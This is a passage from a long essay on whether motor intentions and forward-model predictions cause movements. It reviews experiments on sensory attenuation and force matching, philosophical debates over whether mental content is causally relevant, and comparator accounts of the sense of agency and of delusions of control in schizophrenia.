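But the results do not show that intentions never cause movements. The current may have been strong enough to produce an urge but too weak, or too unnatural in its pattern, to produce the activity that normally follows. In 1991, Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area in patients with epilepsy, and some reported an urge to move a part of the body. At some sites, a stronger current made that part move. The urge and the movement seem to have been more closely connected at those sites.

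The sample was small, the patients had brain tumours, and the only evidence about their experience was what they said during surgery. Desmurget and colleagues suggested that the parietal stimulation had activated predictions of movement, and that people are normally aware of these predictions rather than of the movement itself. This would explain why a patient could believe she had moved when she had not. But the activity may not have been a prediction, since activity that represented a goal might also make someone feel she wanted to move.

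### Changing what a movement feels like

Researchers can also change the sensations that a movement causes, without interfering with the brain. People usually feel a touch less strongly if they produce it themselves, an effect called sensory attenuation. If a forward model's prediction weakens the touch, a touch that no longer fits the movement should feel stronger.

In 1998, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Daniel Wolpert and Chris Frith scanned a few people's brains while a piece of foam stroked their palms. The somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, was less active when people moved the foam themselves than when an experimenter moved it. The cerebellum was less active during movements that produced a touch than during movements that did not. These differences fit the forward-model explanation, but the scans could not show that a signal from the cerebellum reduced the activity in the cortex.

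Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert followed this up with a more informative experiment in 1999. Participants moved a robot with one hand, and a second robot copied the movement by stroking their other palm. The experimenters could delay the stroke by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or rotate its direction by 30, 60 or 90 degrees. Participants rated the stroke as more ticklish as the delay rose to 200 milliseconds and as the rotation rose to 90 degrees. They made the same kind of movement and felt the same kind of stroke throughout, and only the match between the two changed, so merely moving or causing a touch cannot explain the results.

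Sukhwinder Shergill, Paul Bays and colleagues then measured attenuation in units of force, in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003). They had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's finger and asked them to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by an average of 38% a turn. At that rate, 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, becomes 5 newtons after five turns. If people feel their own presses less strongly than other people's, each will press too hard without meaning to.

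The force-matching task that Shergill and colleagues introduced isolates this effect. Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*. A motor presses a lever onto the participant's left index finger, and she then has to reproduce the force. When she presses the lever with her right index finger, she consistently presses too hard. She is much more accurate when she controls the motor with a joystick or slider, although in both cases she produces the force on her own finger. According to the forward-model explanation, the motor system has learned what one finger pressing on another feels like, but not how a slider affects a motor.

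### Four explanations of attenuation

Other explanations also predict that self-produced sensations will sometimes feel weaker, but they differ about when.

| Explanation | Why the sensation feels weaker | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Forward model | The brain uses a prediction of the sensation to weaken it | Attenuation depends on how well the sensation fits the movement |
| Gating | Activity or touch in the moving limb dulls sensation without any prediction | Attenuation depends on what the moving limb does and feels |
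| Active inference | The brain gives sensory evidence less weight so that a movement can begin | Attenuation accompanies movement, and sensations feel weaker when they are less certain |
| Regression to the mean | People judge a predictable stimulus to be closer to the average than it is | Strong stimuli feel weaker and weak ones stronger, whoever causes them |

Gating occurs in moving limbs, but it may not explain why the passive finger feels less in the force-matching task. Valè and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bays and Wolpert in which 16 people pressed on a sensor with one finger while a motor applied half, all or double that force to the other. To produce the same force on the passive finger, participants had to press four times as hard in the half-force condition as in the double-force condition. If activity or touch in the pressing finger caused the attenuation, it should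 have been strongest when participants pressed hardest, but the estimated attenuation was nearly identical in all three conditions.

This is strong evidence against gating by the pressing finger. The size of the attenuation is less certain because the experiment had no slider condition, so Valè and colleagues had to use a baseline from a different group of people.

Bays and colleagues had also found that a touch on the passive finger feels weaker if people expect their fingers to make contact, even on trials when that contact doesn't happen. The touch does not feel weaker when people make the same movement without expecting contact, or when both fingers are pressed from outside. An explanation that cites only movement or touch cannot account for this pattern.

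### Does the brain subtract or divide?

Valè and colleagues also asked how the brain weakens a touch. It might subtract a fixed amount, or divide the sensation by a fixed factor. To make a weakened press feel as strong as the original force, a person has to make up for whatever the brain removes. If F is the force she settles on with the slider and K is the strength of the attenuation, then:

- Subtraction: direct force = F + K
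- Division: direct force = K × F

Suppose she settles on 2 newtons with the slider and 3.2 newtons when pressing directly. If the brain subtracts a fixed amount, she should also add 1.2 newtons when the slider force is 1 newton, and press with 2.2 newtons. If it divides by a fixed factor, she should press with 1.6 newtons.

The two models also differ about how much her presses vary. A noisy prediction would make K vary from trial to trial, and in the division model this variation has a greater effect on larger forces. The variance of the direct force is then:

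mean(F)² × var(K) + [mean(K)² + var(K)] × var(F)

In one data set from 121 people, K had a mean of 1.61 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A force therefore felt 38% weaker when people produced it directly, since 1 divided by 1.61 is 0.62. If the slider forces vary around 2 newtons with a standard deviation of 0.3, the direct forces should have a standard deviation of 0.57 newtons. If K were the same on every trial, it would be 0.48.

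Valè and colleagues found extra variation of this kind in three data sets covering over 450 people, even when they compared presses of the same average force. In one group of 19 healthy people, the evidence for this was close to neutral. The division model fitted better than the subtraction model in every group, though only slightly better in patients with schizophrenia.

Direct presses might also vary more because pressing is harder to control than moving a slider. Valè and colleagues reply that older people usually control their movements less steadily, yet the older participants did not show more of this extra variation. The oldest group did show the strongest attenuation, with a K of 1.97, compared with 1.45 for young adults.

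According to Valè and colleagues, subtraction would need only a coarse expectation of touch, while division implies a fine prediction of how strong the touch will be. But division does not seem to require such a prediction. Turning down a radio reduces loud and quiet passages by the same proportion without predicting either. In their fitted model, K does not depend on the predicted force. A brain that merely expected self-touch, and reduced all touch sensations on that finger by 38%, would produce the same average forces. If that percentage varied from trial to trial, it would produce the extra variation too.

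### Brain activity before the touch

If a prediction weakens a touch, it should affect the brain before the touch arrives. *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch* (Job, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Twenty-four people tapped a lever with their right index finger, and an inflating membrane touched their left index finger. In one condition the lever was directly above the left finger, as if one finger were pressing the other through an object. In another it was 25 cm to the right, so the hands were not positioned for self-touch, but the movement, the touch and their timing were the same. In a third condition, participants felt the touch without moving.

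About 50 milliseconds after the touch, the somatosensory cortex responded less when the hands were aligned than in either other condition. A later response, at about 100 milliseconds, was equally reduced in both movement conditions. The early reduction therefore depends on where the hands are, while the later one occurs with any touch that people cause themselves.

Job and colleagues also found a difference before the touch. They subtracted recordings in which the same tap produced no touch, to remove activity due to the movement itself, and found that beta rhythms (13 to 30 cycles per second) over the sensorimotor cortex were weaker when the hands were aligned. These rhythms often weaken before a movement or an expected touch. The difference only just passed their threshold for statistical significance.

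The study also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one area improves forecasts of activity in another. Activity in the cerebellum improved forecasts for the somatosensory cortex more when the hands were aligned. Alignment made no significant difference in the reverse direction, from the somatosensory cortex to the cerebellum.

Despite its name, Granger causality does not show that one area causes changes in another. A third area that sends signals to both, with a longer delay to the cortex, could produce the same result. The experimenters changed the lever's position, so they can conclude that alignment affected activity before the touch, but they did not intervene on the cerebellum. A direct test would disrupt the cerebellum just before self-touch, as Miall and colleagues did just before a reach, and measure whether the touch felt stronger.

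The effects on perception were also modest. In a separate task with a 2-newton tap, self-touch felt about 0.15 newtons (roughly 7%) weaker than external touch and 0.08 newtons (roughly 4%) weaker than touch with the hands misaligned. Both reductions are far smaller than the 38% in force matching. Attenuation may differ between brief taps and sustained presses, so a figure from one task should not be treated as a general measure of its strength.

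### Could it be regression to the mean?

*Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences* (Johnen and Zimmermann, 2025) proposes an explanation without forward models. In three experiments, 330 people heard two tones and judged which was louder. The first tone was between 40 and 80 decibels, and one group produced it by pressing a key. This group overestimated quiet tones and underestimated loud ones. The tendency was only half as strong in people who heard the first tone at an unpredictable time.

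The tendency seemed to depend on whether people could predict when the tone would come. It was about as strong when two moving bars or a flashing cross showed them when to expect the tone as when they pressed the key. The data were three to four times as likely under the hypothesis that the groups did not differ as under the hypothesis that they did. Johnen and Zimmermann conclude that an efference copy may be unnecessary.

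In their last experiment, 80% of the tones that people produced were loud in one condition, and 80% were quiet in the other. People overestimated the loudness of the rare quiet tones by about 4 decibels, and underestimated the loudness of the rare loud ones. This supports the idea that they judged each tone partly by what they were used to. It would also explain why earlier studies disagreed, since those that used loud tones would find that self-produced sounds seemed quieter (attenuation), while those that used quiet tones would find that they seemed louder (enhancement). A forward model whose only function is to cancel predicted sensations cannot explain enhancement.

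But regression to the mean does not explain the results for touch. It predicts that people will press too hard when matching weak forces and too gently when matching strong ones. Valè and colleagues found roughly this pattern with the slider, which they attribute to memory. When people pressed directly, they pressed too hard at every level. Comparing direct presses with slider settings removes the effect of memory, which is common to both.

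The taps in Job and colleagues' experiment pose another difficulty. The 2-newton tap was exactly the average of the forces that participants compared it with, so regression to that average would not have changed how it felt. If the standard was instead the average touch of everyday life, touch with misaligned hands should have felt as weak as self-touch, because people could predict its timing just as well.

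Results for sound are less clear. Giannini, Nierhaus and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation*, tested 28 people in virtual reality. Participants either reached for a virtual ball or kept still while the ball came to them, and contact produced a click or an electrical pulse to the fingertip. Clicks seemed quieter when people had reached for the ball. Predictable timing alone cannot explain this, because participants could see when contact would happen in both conditions. The felt intensity of the electrical pulses did not differ between conditions. This may be because touching a ball does not normally feel like an electrical pulse, but the result shows that moving to cause a sensation is not always enough to weaken it.

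Active inference is harder to test against the forward-model explanation because both use predictions to explain attenuation. In active inference, a prediction moves the arm, and the brain gives the senses less weight because they at first contradict that prediction. To explain force matching, Harriet Brown and colleagues added in 2013 that people perceive a force as weaker when the brain is less certain of it.

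Valè and colleagues call this assumption ad hoc and say it conflicts with other research on perception. The forward-model explanation accounts more easily for the extra variation they found, because noise in the prediction would produce it. But Brown's model could include such noise too, so the finding does not rule that model out. An experiment that varied how certain people were about a touch, while keeping the predicted touch the same, would better distinguish the two explanations.

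### How specific is the prediction?

It takes more evidence to show that a signal carries a prediction than to show that it has effects, and still more to show that it carries one particular prediction. Desmurget and colleagues' stimulation shows only that activity in certain areas has effects. Sommer and Wurtz's experiments provide stronger evidence, because the errors after they silenced the relay depended on the movement the animal had just made. In touch, the best evidence that the signal is a prediction is that attenuation occurs when contact is expected, even if no contact occurs.

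There is also good evidence that the prediction concerns timing. Job and colleagues cite experiments in which people repeatedly felt a delayed touch after a tap. Over several hundred trials, the delayed touch came to feel weaker and an immediate touch came to feel stronger. Repeated exposure to the delay changed the motor system's learned prediction, which changed when touch felt weakest. A general dulling of touch during movement would not change in this way.

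The timing is not very precise, though. In the experiment by Cemeljic and Kilteni, a motor tapped people's left hand while their right hand was still on its way there. With their eyes open, participants felt the taps grow weaker as contact approached. When blindfolded, they felt them as about equally weak throughout. In both cases, the taps felt weaker than taps at rest, although participants had not caused them. If a forward model is responsible, its prediction must affect touch well before the predicted moment of contact.

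Predictions of location seem to be even coarser. Cemeljic and Kilteni had people reach towards the index or ring finger of the left hand, and whether they reached towards the finger that felt the tap made no detectable difference. The brain may predict which hand will feel a touch without predicting which finger, or it may make a more exact prediction but use it crudely.

What counts as the right place also depends on vision. Fritz, Bayer and Zimmermann (2025), in *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation*, showed people a virtual left arm and had them touch it with their right hand. On some trials, the hand was actually touching an object 4 or 6 cm to the side of their arm, while a motor vibrated on the arm. Attenuation occurred at all positions as long as people saw themselves touching their arm. When they couldn't see the virtual arm, attenuation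 was strongest where they felt their arm to be. So if the signal represents contact between hand and arm, it can represent contact that isn't happening.

Researchers have not settled whether the signal predicts the strength of a touch. One test would be to let people get used to a motor that passes on exactly the force they press with, then double the force on a single trial without warning. If the brain weakens only the force it predicted, the extra force should feel as strong as an external one. If it weakens all touch on the finger that receives the force, the whole force should feel weaker by the usual proportion.

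## Can a motor representation be a cause because of what it represents?

Suppose further experiments confirm that the motor system predicts where the hand is, and that changing the prediction changes the reach. We could still doubt that what the prediction represents has anything to do with its effects. In 1988, Dretske illustrated this doubt with a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the sound breaks the glass because of its pitch and volume, and would do so even if the words meant something else or nothing at all.

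Neural states may be similar. When a neuron in the woman's motor system fires, it releases a chemical, and the next neuron responds to the amount released. If such physical properties are enough to produce the rest of the reach, the content of the neural state seems to contribute nothing. In a 1990 passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, Dretske raised the general worry that an event may have both a meaning and physical effects, but its meaning would not help to explain those effects.

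### Changing the prediction without moving the hand

The philosopher James Woodward developed a test for causes based on interventions. *Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) states that, on this test, X causes Y if and only if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed only X would change Y. The intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, so a drug that silenced the forward model but also weakened the arm would not be a fair test of the forward model. *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* (Rescorla, 2018) argues that psychologists explain behaviour in this way, by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had changed someone's psychological states.

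In the earlier numerical example, the forward model placed the hand at 10 cm, the senses placed it at 12 cm, and a gain of 0.25 gave an estimate of 10.5 cm. Imagine that a researcher could set the prediction to 12 cm without changing the hand, the sensed position or the gain. The new estimate would be:

12 + 0.25 × (12 − 12) = 12

The estimate rises by 1.5 cm. If the cup is at 20 cm and the next command covers the whole remaining distance, the command will specify a movement of 8 cm instead of 9.5 cm. The hand has not moved, so its position cannot explain the difference. By Woodward's test, the prediction is a cause of the command.

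A prediction could also fail this test. If the gain were 1, the estimate would equal the sensed position whatever the forward model predicted, so the intervention would change nothing, even though the prediction might still correlate very well with the hand's position.

Real interventions are much cruder. Miall and colleagues used magnetic pulses that could not set the prediction to a chosen value, but the errors the pulses caused are some evidence that the real system depends on its estimate as the equations describe.

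### Content or vehicle?

The imagined intervention changes both what the neurons represent and how they fire. To move the prediction from 10 to 12 cm, the researcher has to change the firing rate of some neurons, perhaps from 50 to 60 times a second. A sceptic can say that the faster firing changed the command and that "12 cm" is only our label for that firing. Similarly, if the soprano sings a new word on a higher note and the glass breaks, the new word did not help to break it.

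Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply by distinguishing what a system does from how well it succeeds. Their example is a rat that finds food in a maze using an internal map, formed by cells in the hippocampus, a brain area. If we distorted the map, the rat would take a different route, but it could do as well as before if we rearranged the maze to match the distorted map. The vehicle therefore explains the rat's route, but only the match between the vehicle and the maze explains its success.

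The same reasoning applies to the reach. In the table, the cup is at 20 cm and a single command covers the whole distance from the estimated position to the cup.

| Estimated position | Real position | Distance commanded | Where the hand lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 cm | 10.5 cm | 9.5 cm | 20 cm, at the cup |
| 12 cm | 10.5 cm | 8 cm | 18.5 cm, too short |
| 10.5 cm | 12 cm | 9.5 cm | 21.5 cm, too far |
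| 12 cm | 12 cm | 8 cm | 20 cm, at the cup |

The error in where the hand lands always equals its real position minus its estimated position. Raising the estimate from 10.5 to 12 cm spoils the reach if the hand is at 10.5 cm and corrects it if the hand is at 12 cm. To predict whether the woman will reach her cup, we therefore have to know whether the estimate is accurate as well as how the neurons fire.

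This is a good argument that accuracy helps to cause success. It shows less about the movement itself, because the distance commanded depends only on the estimate. Researchers in motor control ask both why her muscles contracted as they did and why her hand arrived at the cup. The state of her brain and body is enough to answer the first question, but to answer the second we also need the relation between the estimate and the hand.

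### If the firing is sufficient, is there anything left for content to cause?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that physical causes leave no room for separate mental ones. He was arguing against nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend on physical states but are not identical with them. His argument relies on what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls the causal exclusion principle, that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause. The woman's muscles contracted because motor neurons released a chemical, and the neurons released it because of earlier firing in her brain. If that firing was sufficient to cause the contraction, the principle seems to rule out the content of her motor representation as a further cause.

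*Content and causation* lists the options that remain if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause: psychological states have no physical effects, they are identical with physical states, or every action has two sufficient causes. *What’s Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism* (2023) explains that Kim was convinced that mental causes exist and concluded that nonreductive physicalism is false.

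Identifying mental states with neural ones would avoid the problem. Some philosophers have argued that neuroprosthetics, devices that people control with signals from their brains, show that the mental has physical effects. Pernu (2018), in *Mental causation via neuroprosthetics*, replies that the devices support this conclusion only if the mental is identical with the neural. But content is harder to identify with neural activity. If the content of a firing pattern depends partly on the pattern's relation to the hand, that content cannot be identical with the firing alone.

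The best reply to Kim is that a cause should be proportional to its effect. In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at red things. It sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would also have pecked at a crimson one. The triangle's being red is a better candidate for the cause because it leaves out the exact shade, which made no difference.

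List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, treat causes as difference-makers, meaning that the effect occurs if the cause does and would not have occurred without it. Suppose a thousand neurons carry the prediction that the hand is at 12 cm. Many slightly different patterns of firing would have carried the same prediction and led to the same command. If this exact pattern had not occurred, one of the others probably would have, so the exact pattern did not make the difference. But the command would have changed if the prediction had not been 12 cm, so the prediction counts as a cause. List and Menzies conclude that whether the exclusion principle holds depends on the facts of the case, and that one important version of it supports higher-level causes.

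If the command changed with every small variation in the pattern, the exact pattern would be the better candidate for its cause. Neuroscientists could test this by comparing movements in which the same prediction came from different patterns.

Kim's defenders can reject this account of causation. If causing something means producing it by a physical process, the exact firing pattern can produce the command even if another pattern would have produced it too. Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that Woodward's test supports Kim, because nobody can change the prediction while holding the firing fixed. Woodward (2008), in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, had already rejected the question whether the mental state or its physical basis is the real cause, on the grounds that no intervention could answer it. Woodward seems right. We also cannot change the temperature of a gas while holding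 the motion of every molecule fixed, but heating a gas still makes it expand.

However, proportionality does not by itself show that content is a cause. It favours a property that many firing patterns share, and that property could be internal, such as a tendency to affect the next circuit in a certain way.

### Can history make a difference now?

On most theories, the content of a brain state depends on things outside that state. On Shea's account, for example, the content of the woman's prediction depends on what her neural activity correlates with and on the successes that evolution or learning has favoured. But suppose an exact physical duplicate of her came into existence a second ago. Its neurons would fire and its arm would move just as hers do, although it had never learned anything. Her history therefore seems irrelevant to what her neurons are doing now. According to the philosopher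 Carrie Figdor, most writers on the subject deny that such outside facts can give a state its causal powers, or find the idea highly problematic, but she argues that computational theories of mind are compatible with it.

Dretske replied by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room cools, the metal strip in a thermostat bends and triggers the heating. To explain why this bending turns on the heating rather than opening the garage door, we have to cite the electrician who wired it that way. The wiring is a structuring cause, and the electrician chose it because the bend indicates the temperature.

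In the woman's case, learning took the electrician's place. It connected neural activity that correlated with the position of her hand to the circuits that control her arm. That activity now triggers a command, but the connections exist because of what the activity used to indicate. If it had correlated with the position of her foot instead, she would have developed different connections and her arm would now respond differently.

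Critics have objected that this account explains why a kind of state has a kind of effect, but not how content contributes to any particular movement. This objection seems correct, because the structuring causes acted years before the movement. Another objection is that learning responds to individual errors, not to the general fact that some activity indicates where the hand is. This objection is less damaging, because the errors would have been different if the activity had not tracked the hand.

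Shea answers that content explains success. Whether the woman's hand reaches her cup depends partly on her surroundings, so her brain's relation to those surroundings can help to explain it. The duplicate would also reach the cup, because its prediction would match the position of its hand. But on Shea's account, its states would at first have no content, because it has no history. A present match is therefore enough to explain one successful reach. The woman's history explains why her predictions match reliably and not by luck.

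Bernache Maldonado (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, raises a problem for theories that derive a state's content from its effects. The state must have those effects before it can have the content, so the content cannot produce them. If a motor command means "grasp the cup" only because it makes the hand grasp the cup, its meaning does not help to explain the grasp. Dretske's account avoids this problem because the state indicates something before it controls anything. Shea could reply that past effects can give a state content that helps to explain later ones.

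### Does the computation do all the work?

Even if content is real, the calculation does not seem to depend on it. The filter multiplies and adds numbers in the same way whether they represent a hand or a ship. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, call this objection the sensitivity argument. According to this argument, content is causally irrelevant because computations are not sensitive to it.

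Rescorla, in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, rejects the view behind this argument that a computer only manipulates symbols according to their form. His interventionist approach fits how scientists use the Kalman filter. Suppose the forward model's prediction became less reliable and its variance rose from 1 to 3. If the system adjusted for this, the gain would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and the estimate would move from 10.5 to 11 cm. We can explain the change by citing the hand's predicted position and the prediction's reliability, without knowing how any neuron fires. A sceptic could still say that "the hand's predicted position" is a convenient name for a number.

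Harbecke and Shagrir accept that computation may be insensitive to content but deny that this makes content irrelevant. They rely on the fact that one physical system can fit several computational descriptions. In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes a system connected to sensors and an arm. We could build a version in which the output is high if both sensors are active, medium if one is, and low if neither is. If the arm moves whenever the output is at least medium, we would say that the system computes the logical function OR. If the arm moves only when the output is high, we would say that it computes AND. The system's internal workings are the same in both cases. Shagrir suggests that content may settle which function the system computes. If so, an explanation that cites the computation already depends on content.

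Egan regards everyday content as a gloss on the computation. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she points out that Shagrir's view would make the description of the computation partly a gloss too. His example shows that a system's connections to the world can affect which computation we cite. But in motor control, the connection to the arm is a physical fact that we can state without mentioning content.

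We can at least require that the description correspond to real causes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) proposes that a physical system performs a computation when the computational model is a causal abstraction of the system, so that changes in the model correspond to changes in the system's physical states and their effects. For the forward model, any firing pattern that we label "12 cm" would have to affect the estimate as the equation specifies. Labels that pass this test are not arbitrary, but the test does not show whether the number is about a hand or a ship. The case for content has to rely on what happens outside the computation, particularly whether the reach succeeds.

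### Hornsby's argument about persons

Hornsby thinks it is a mistake to look for mental causation inside the brain. She begins with Descartes, who held that the soul moves a gland in the middle of the brain, which drives fluid through the nerves to the muscles. If the soul wills the hand to move, it seems to have a magical power to move something at a distance. It could move the hand indirectly, by moving the gland, but Hornsby thinks a rational being can do this only if it knows how the gland affects the hand, and people can move their hands without knowing anything about glands.

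Hornsby argues that physicalists face the same dilemma. If the woman's trying to reach her cup is an event in a small part of her brain, that part is too far from the hand to move it directly. To move it indirectly, it would have to know how nerves affect hands. Hornsby concludes that we can find mental causation only by considering the whole person. If we ask how the woman can move her hand when she wants to, the correct answer, in Hornsby's view, is that she just can.

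This argument holds brain events to a condition that applies only to agents. A spark can destroy a house by igniting gas, even though it knows nothing about gas. Hornsby expects physicalists to deny that they treat parts of the brain as agents, and replies that their account then contains nothing that could make a person's action intelligible. Her reply gives us good grounds not to say that a motor command acts for reasons, but it does not show that the command has no effects or that its content is irrelevant to them. Hornsby herself allows scientists to posit subpersonal states with representational content, as long as they do not assume that people's thoughts have the same kind of content.

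Dennett's 1969 remark about a person's real reason is hard to reconcile with Hornsby's view. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* quotes him as saying that the information processing that causes his action must include "an event with the content of my real reason". Suppose the woman wants coffee and also wants to keep her brother from taking the blue cup, but she reaches for it because of only one of these desires. On Dennett's view, her real reason is the one whose content belongs to an event that caused the reach.

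Hornsby can answer without mentioning brain events. Someone who gets on a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster would have taken a different bus if she had thought differently. Eronen, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, develops a position of this kind, on which beliefs and desires are real causes by Woodward's standard but not necessarily brain states. If we convince the woman that the cup is empty and she no longer reaches for it, her belief made a difference.

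This works less well if either of her reasons would have been enough on its own. Removing the one she acted on would then make no difference, because she would have reached for the cup anyway. We need to know how the reach came about, and Dennett at least says what to look for. But his remark does not turn motor representations into reasons. The event he describes would need a content such as "there is coffee in the cup", whereas her motor system represents her hand closing on the cup.

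### Does a "subpersonal cause" make sense?

Subpersonal explanations are usually vertical, meaning that they explain a capacity by its components. The forward model's ability to predict partly constitutes the woman's ability to reach accurately, so it does not cause that ability. But the parts of a system can affect each other over time. We explain the circulation of the blood by the heart's capacity to pump, and each heartbeat also causes blood to move. Similarly, a prediction at one moment can cause a change in the estimate at the next.

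Since "subpersonal" describes a kind of explanation, as Drayson insists, we can understand a "subpersonal cause" as an ordinary cause that we cite when explaining how the parts of a person work. For example, a prediction made halfway through a reach is part of the reach, so it cannot cause the whole reach, but it can cause the next command or affect where the hand lands.

### When did the motor intention cause the movement?

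"The motor intention caused the movement" is true of the woman's reach if these conditions hold:

- **A state of her motor system specified an outcome, such as her hand closing on the cup, before the movement that it guided.** Gallagher doubts that skilled action needs such representations. Uithol and colleagues question whether there is a separate state of this kind for each level of an action. Active inference can accept the condition, but calls the state a prediction.
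- **An intervention on that state would have changed the movement.** This would be false if the state were only a by-product of the activity that moved her arm, for instance because it received a copy of the command.
- **The movement depended on the outcome that the state specified, and not on the exact pattern of firing.** Graziano and colleagues found some support for this in monkeys. Stimulating one site in the motor cortex tended to bring the hand to the same place from different starting positions. Dynamical accounts give a reason for doubt, since the effect of a pattern may depend on what the rest of the network is doing.

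To say that the motor representation caused the movement because of what it represented, we also have to assume that it really has that content. Shea would say that it has this content because of its role in successful reaches, while Egan would call the content a gloss. Kim would allow the content to be a cause only if it were identical with something physical. Hornsby could accept that a state with this content guided the woman's hand, but would deny that this explains why the woman reached for the cup.

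## Does the comparator explain the experience of controlling one's own actions?

When the woman reaches for her cup, she normally has a sense of agency, the feeling that she is moving her hand. If her brother took her wrist and guided her hand along the same path, she would not have this feeling.

The usual hypothesis is that the sense of agency depends on the comparison between predicted and actual feedback. The woman feels in control if the two match, and the feeling weakens or disappears if they differ. When her brother moves her wrist, her motor system sends no command, so the forward model predicts no movement and the sensations from her arm do not match the prediction. The review *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* considers the comparator model well supported as a theory of motor control, but finds it less clear that the model also explains the sense of agency.

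The experience of controlling one's own actions is hard to study partly because it is faint. *From action intentions to action effects* points out that people rarely have a clear experience of agency, but readily notice when an action does not go as expected. Researchers therefore usually disturb the feedback from a movement and ask people how much control they felt.

### Delusions of control

Some people with schizophrenia believe that somebody else is controlling their movements. A patient may pick up a pen normally but insist that an outside force moved her fingers. Frith developed his account largely to explain such delusions. In 1987, he proposed that they occur when a person's intentions lead to actions but the brain fails to monitor those intentions. According to *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (Lukitsch, 2025), Frith's original comparator checked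 intentions against predicted effects before the action had any effects. Later versions compare the prediction with the feedback that follows. In either version, a fault in the comparison could make a patient's own movement feel as if someone else had caused it.

Several findings support the comparator explanation of delusions of control. In 1989, Frith and John Done reported that patients with these delusions were less likely than other patients to correct their errors when they could not see the results. In 2000, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues found that patients who heard voices or had delusions of control did not show the usual sensory attenuation when they touched themselves. In 2009, Matthis Synofzik and colleagues showed patients rotated images of their own pointing movements. The patients were worse than healthy people at noticing the rotation, and those who noticed it least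 tended to have stronger delusions.

If the forward model were faulty, however, patients should also move clumsily, and Frith and colleagues acknowledged in 2000 that they saw nothing obviously abnormal in these patients' motor control. They concluded that the motor system has and uses accurate predictions, but that the patients are not aware of them. This makes the theory compatible with normal movement, but it also means that the comparator itself may be working. The fault would then lie in whatever process normally makes the predictions conscious, which the model does not describe.

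Patients also make the opposite error. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of agency for movements*, cite a 1997 study by Elena Daprati and others in which patients with symptoms such as delusions tended to mistake another person's hand for their own. A comparator that signalled too many mismatches would make patients disown their own movements, but would not make them claim someone else's. An imprecise prediction could explain why they claim another person's movements, because many different movements would roughly match it. But that makes it harder to explain why the same patients disown movements they did make.

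A mismatch also does not explain what the patients believe. When a doctor taps the woman's knee, her leg kicks without any prediction from her motor system, but she does not conclude that a stranger is controlling her leg. Lukitsch discusses a related objection, that a broken comparator should affect everything a patient does or thinks, but experiences such as having a thought inserted into one's mind often come in short episodes and concern particular subjects.

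Paul Fletcher and Frith suggested in 2009 that the brain gives too much weight to some prediction errors, which then persist, and that patients adopt strange beliefs to explain these errors. This better accounts for why the symptoms are selective, since only some predictions need to be affected. But much of the explanation then depends on how people form beliefs, and the comparator explains only why patients had something odd to explain.

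### Corrections that nobody notices

If people feel the comparator's output, they should notice when it signals an error large enough to change their movement. The experiment Brozzo cites, from Fourneret and Jeannerod's *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects* (1998), suggests otherwise. People trying to draw a straight line corrected for visual distortions of up to 10 degrees, but generally thought their hand had moved much closer to straight ahead than it had.

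In a later tracking task, *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* found that people could not tell a 20-degree rotation from no rotation, although the rotation changed the direction of their movements. They did notice a 60-degree rotation.

The hand corrected for the smaller discrepancies, so the motor system must have registered them in some form. People therefore do not necessarily feel the signal that guides a correction. Defenders of the comparator can add a threshold. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* describes a version of the model in which people lose the sense of agency only when the mismatch exceeds a certain size. This fits the difference between 20 and 60 degrees, but it only restates that people notice large errors and does not explain what changes at the threshold.

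Experience may instead follow a different comparison, between the result a person wants and the result they see. Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants wanted to see a straight line, and they saw one. A 2010 typing experiment by Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump suggests the same thing. Skilled typists used a program that secretly corrected some of their errors and inserted others. They mostly took credit or blame for what appeared on the screen, but their typing slowed only after errors their fingers had made.

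Neither result settles the question of agency. Fourneret and Jeannerod asked participants where their hand had gone, and someone can be wrong about that while being right that she moved it. The two experiments show that a mismatch can affect movement without affecting what people report about the movement.

### Inferring agency from other evidence

According to Moore, the comparator model's most influential rival is Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley's theory of apparent mental causation. On this theory, people infer afterwards that they caused an event if they had a thought just before it that fits the event and no other cause seems likely. In an experiment published in 1999, a participant and an actor moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects. The participant heard words through headphones, and on some trials the actor secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular object,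 such as a swan. Participants were more inclined to say they had intended the stop if they had heard the object's name a few seconds before it than if they had heard the name much earlier or just afterwards.

The participants had not produced the stop, so a match with a prediction about stopping cannot explain their answers. But two people were holding the same device, which made it unusually hard to tell who had done what. The experiment shows that people use inference when the evidence is ambiguous, but not that the woman needs an inference to know that she is lifting her own cup.

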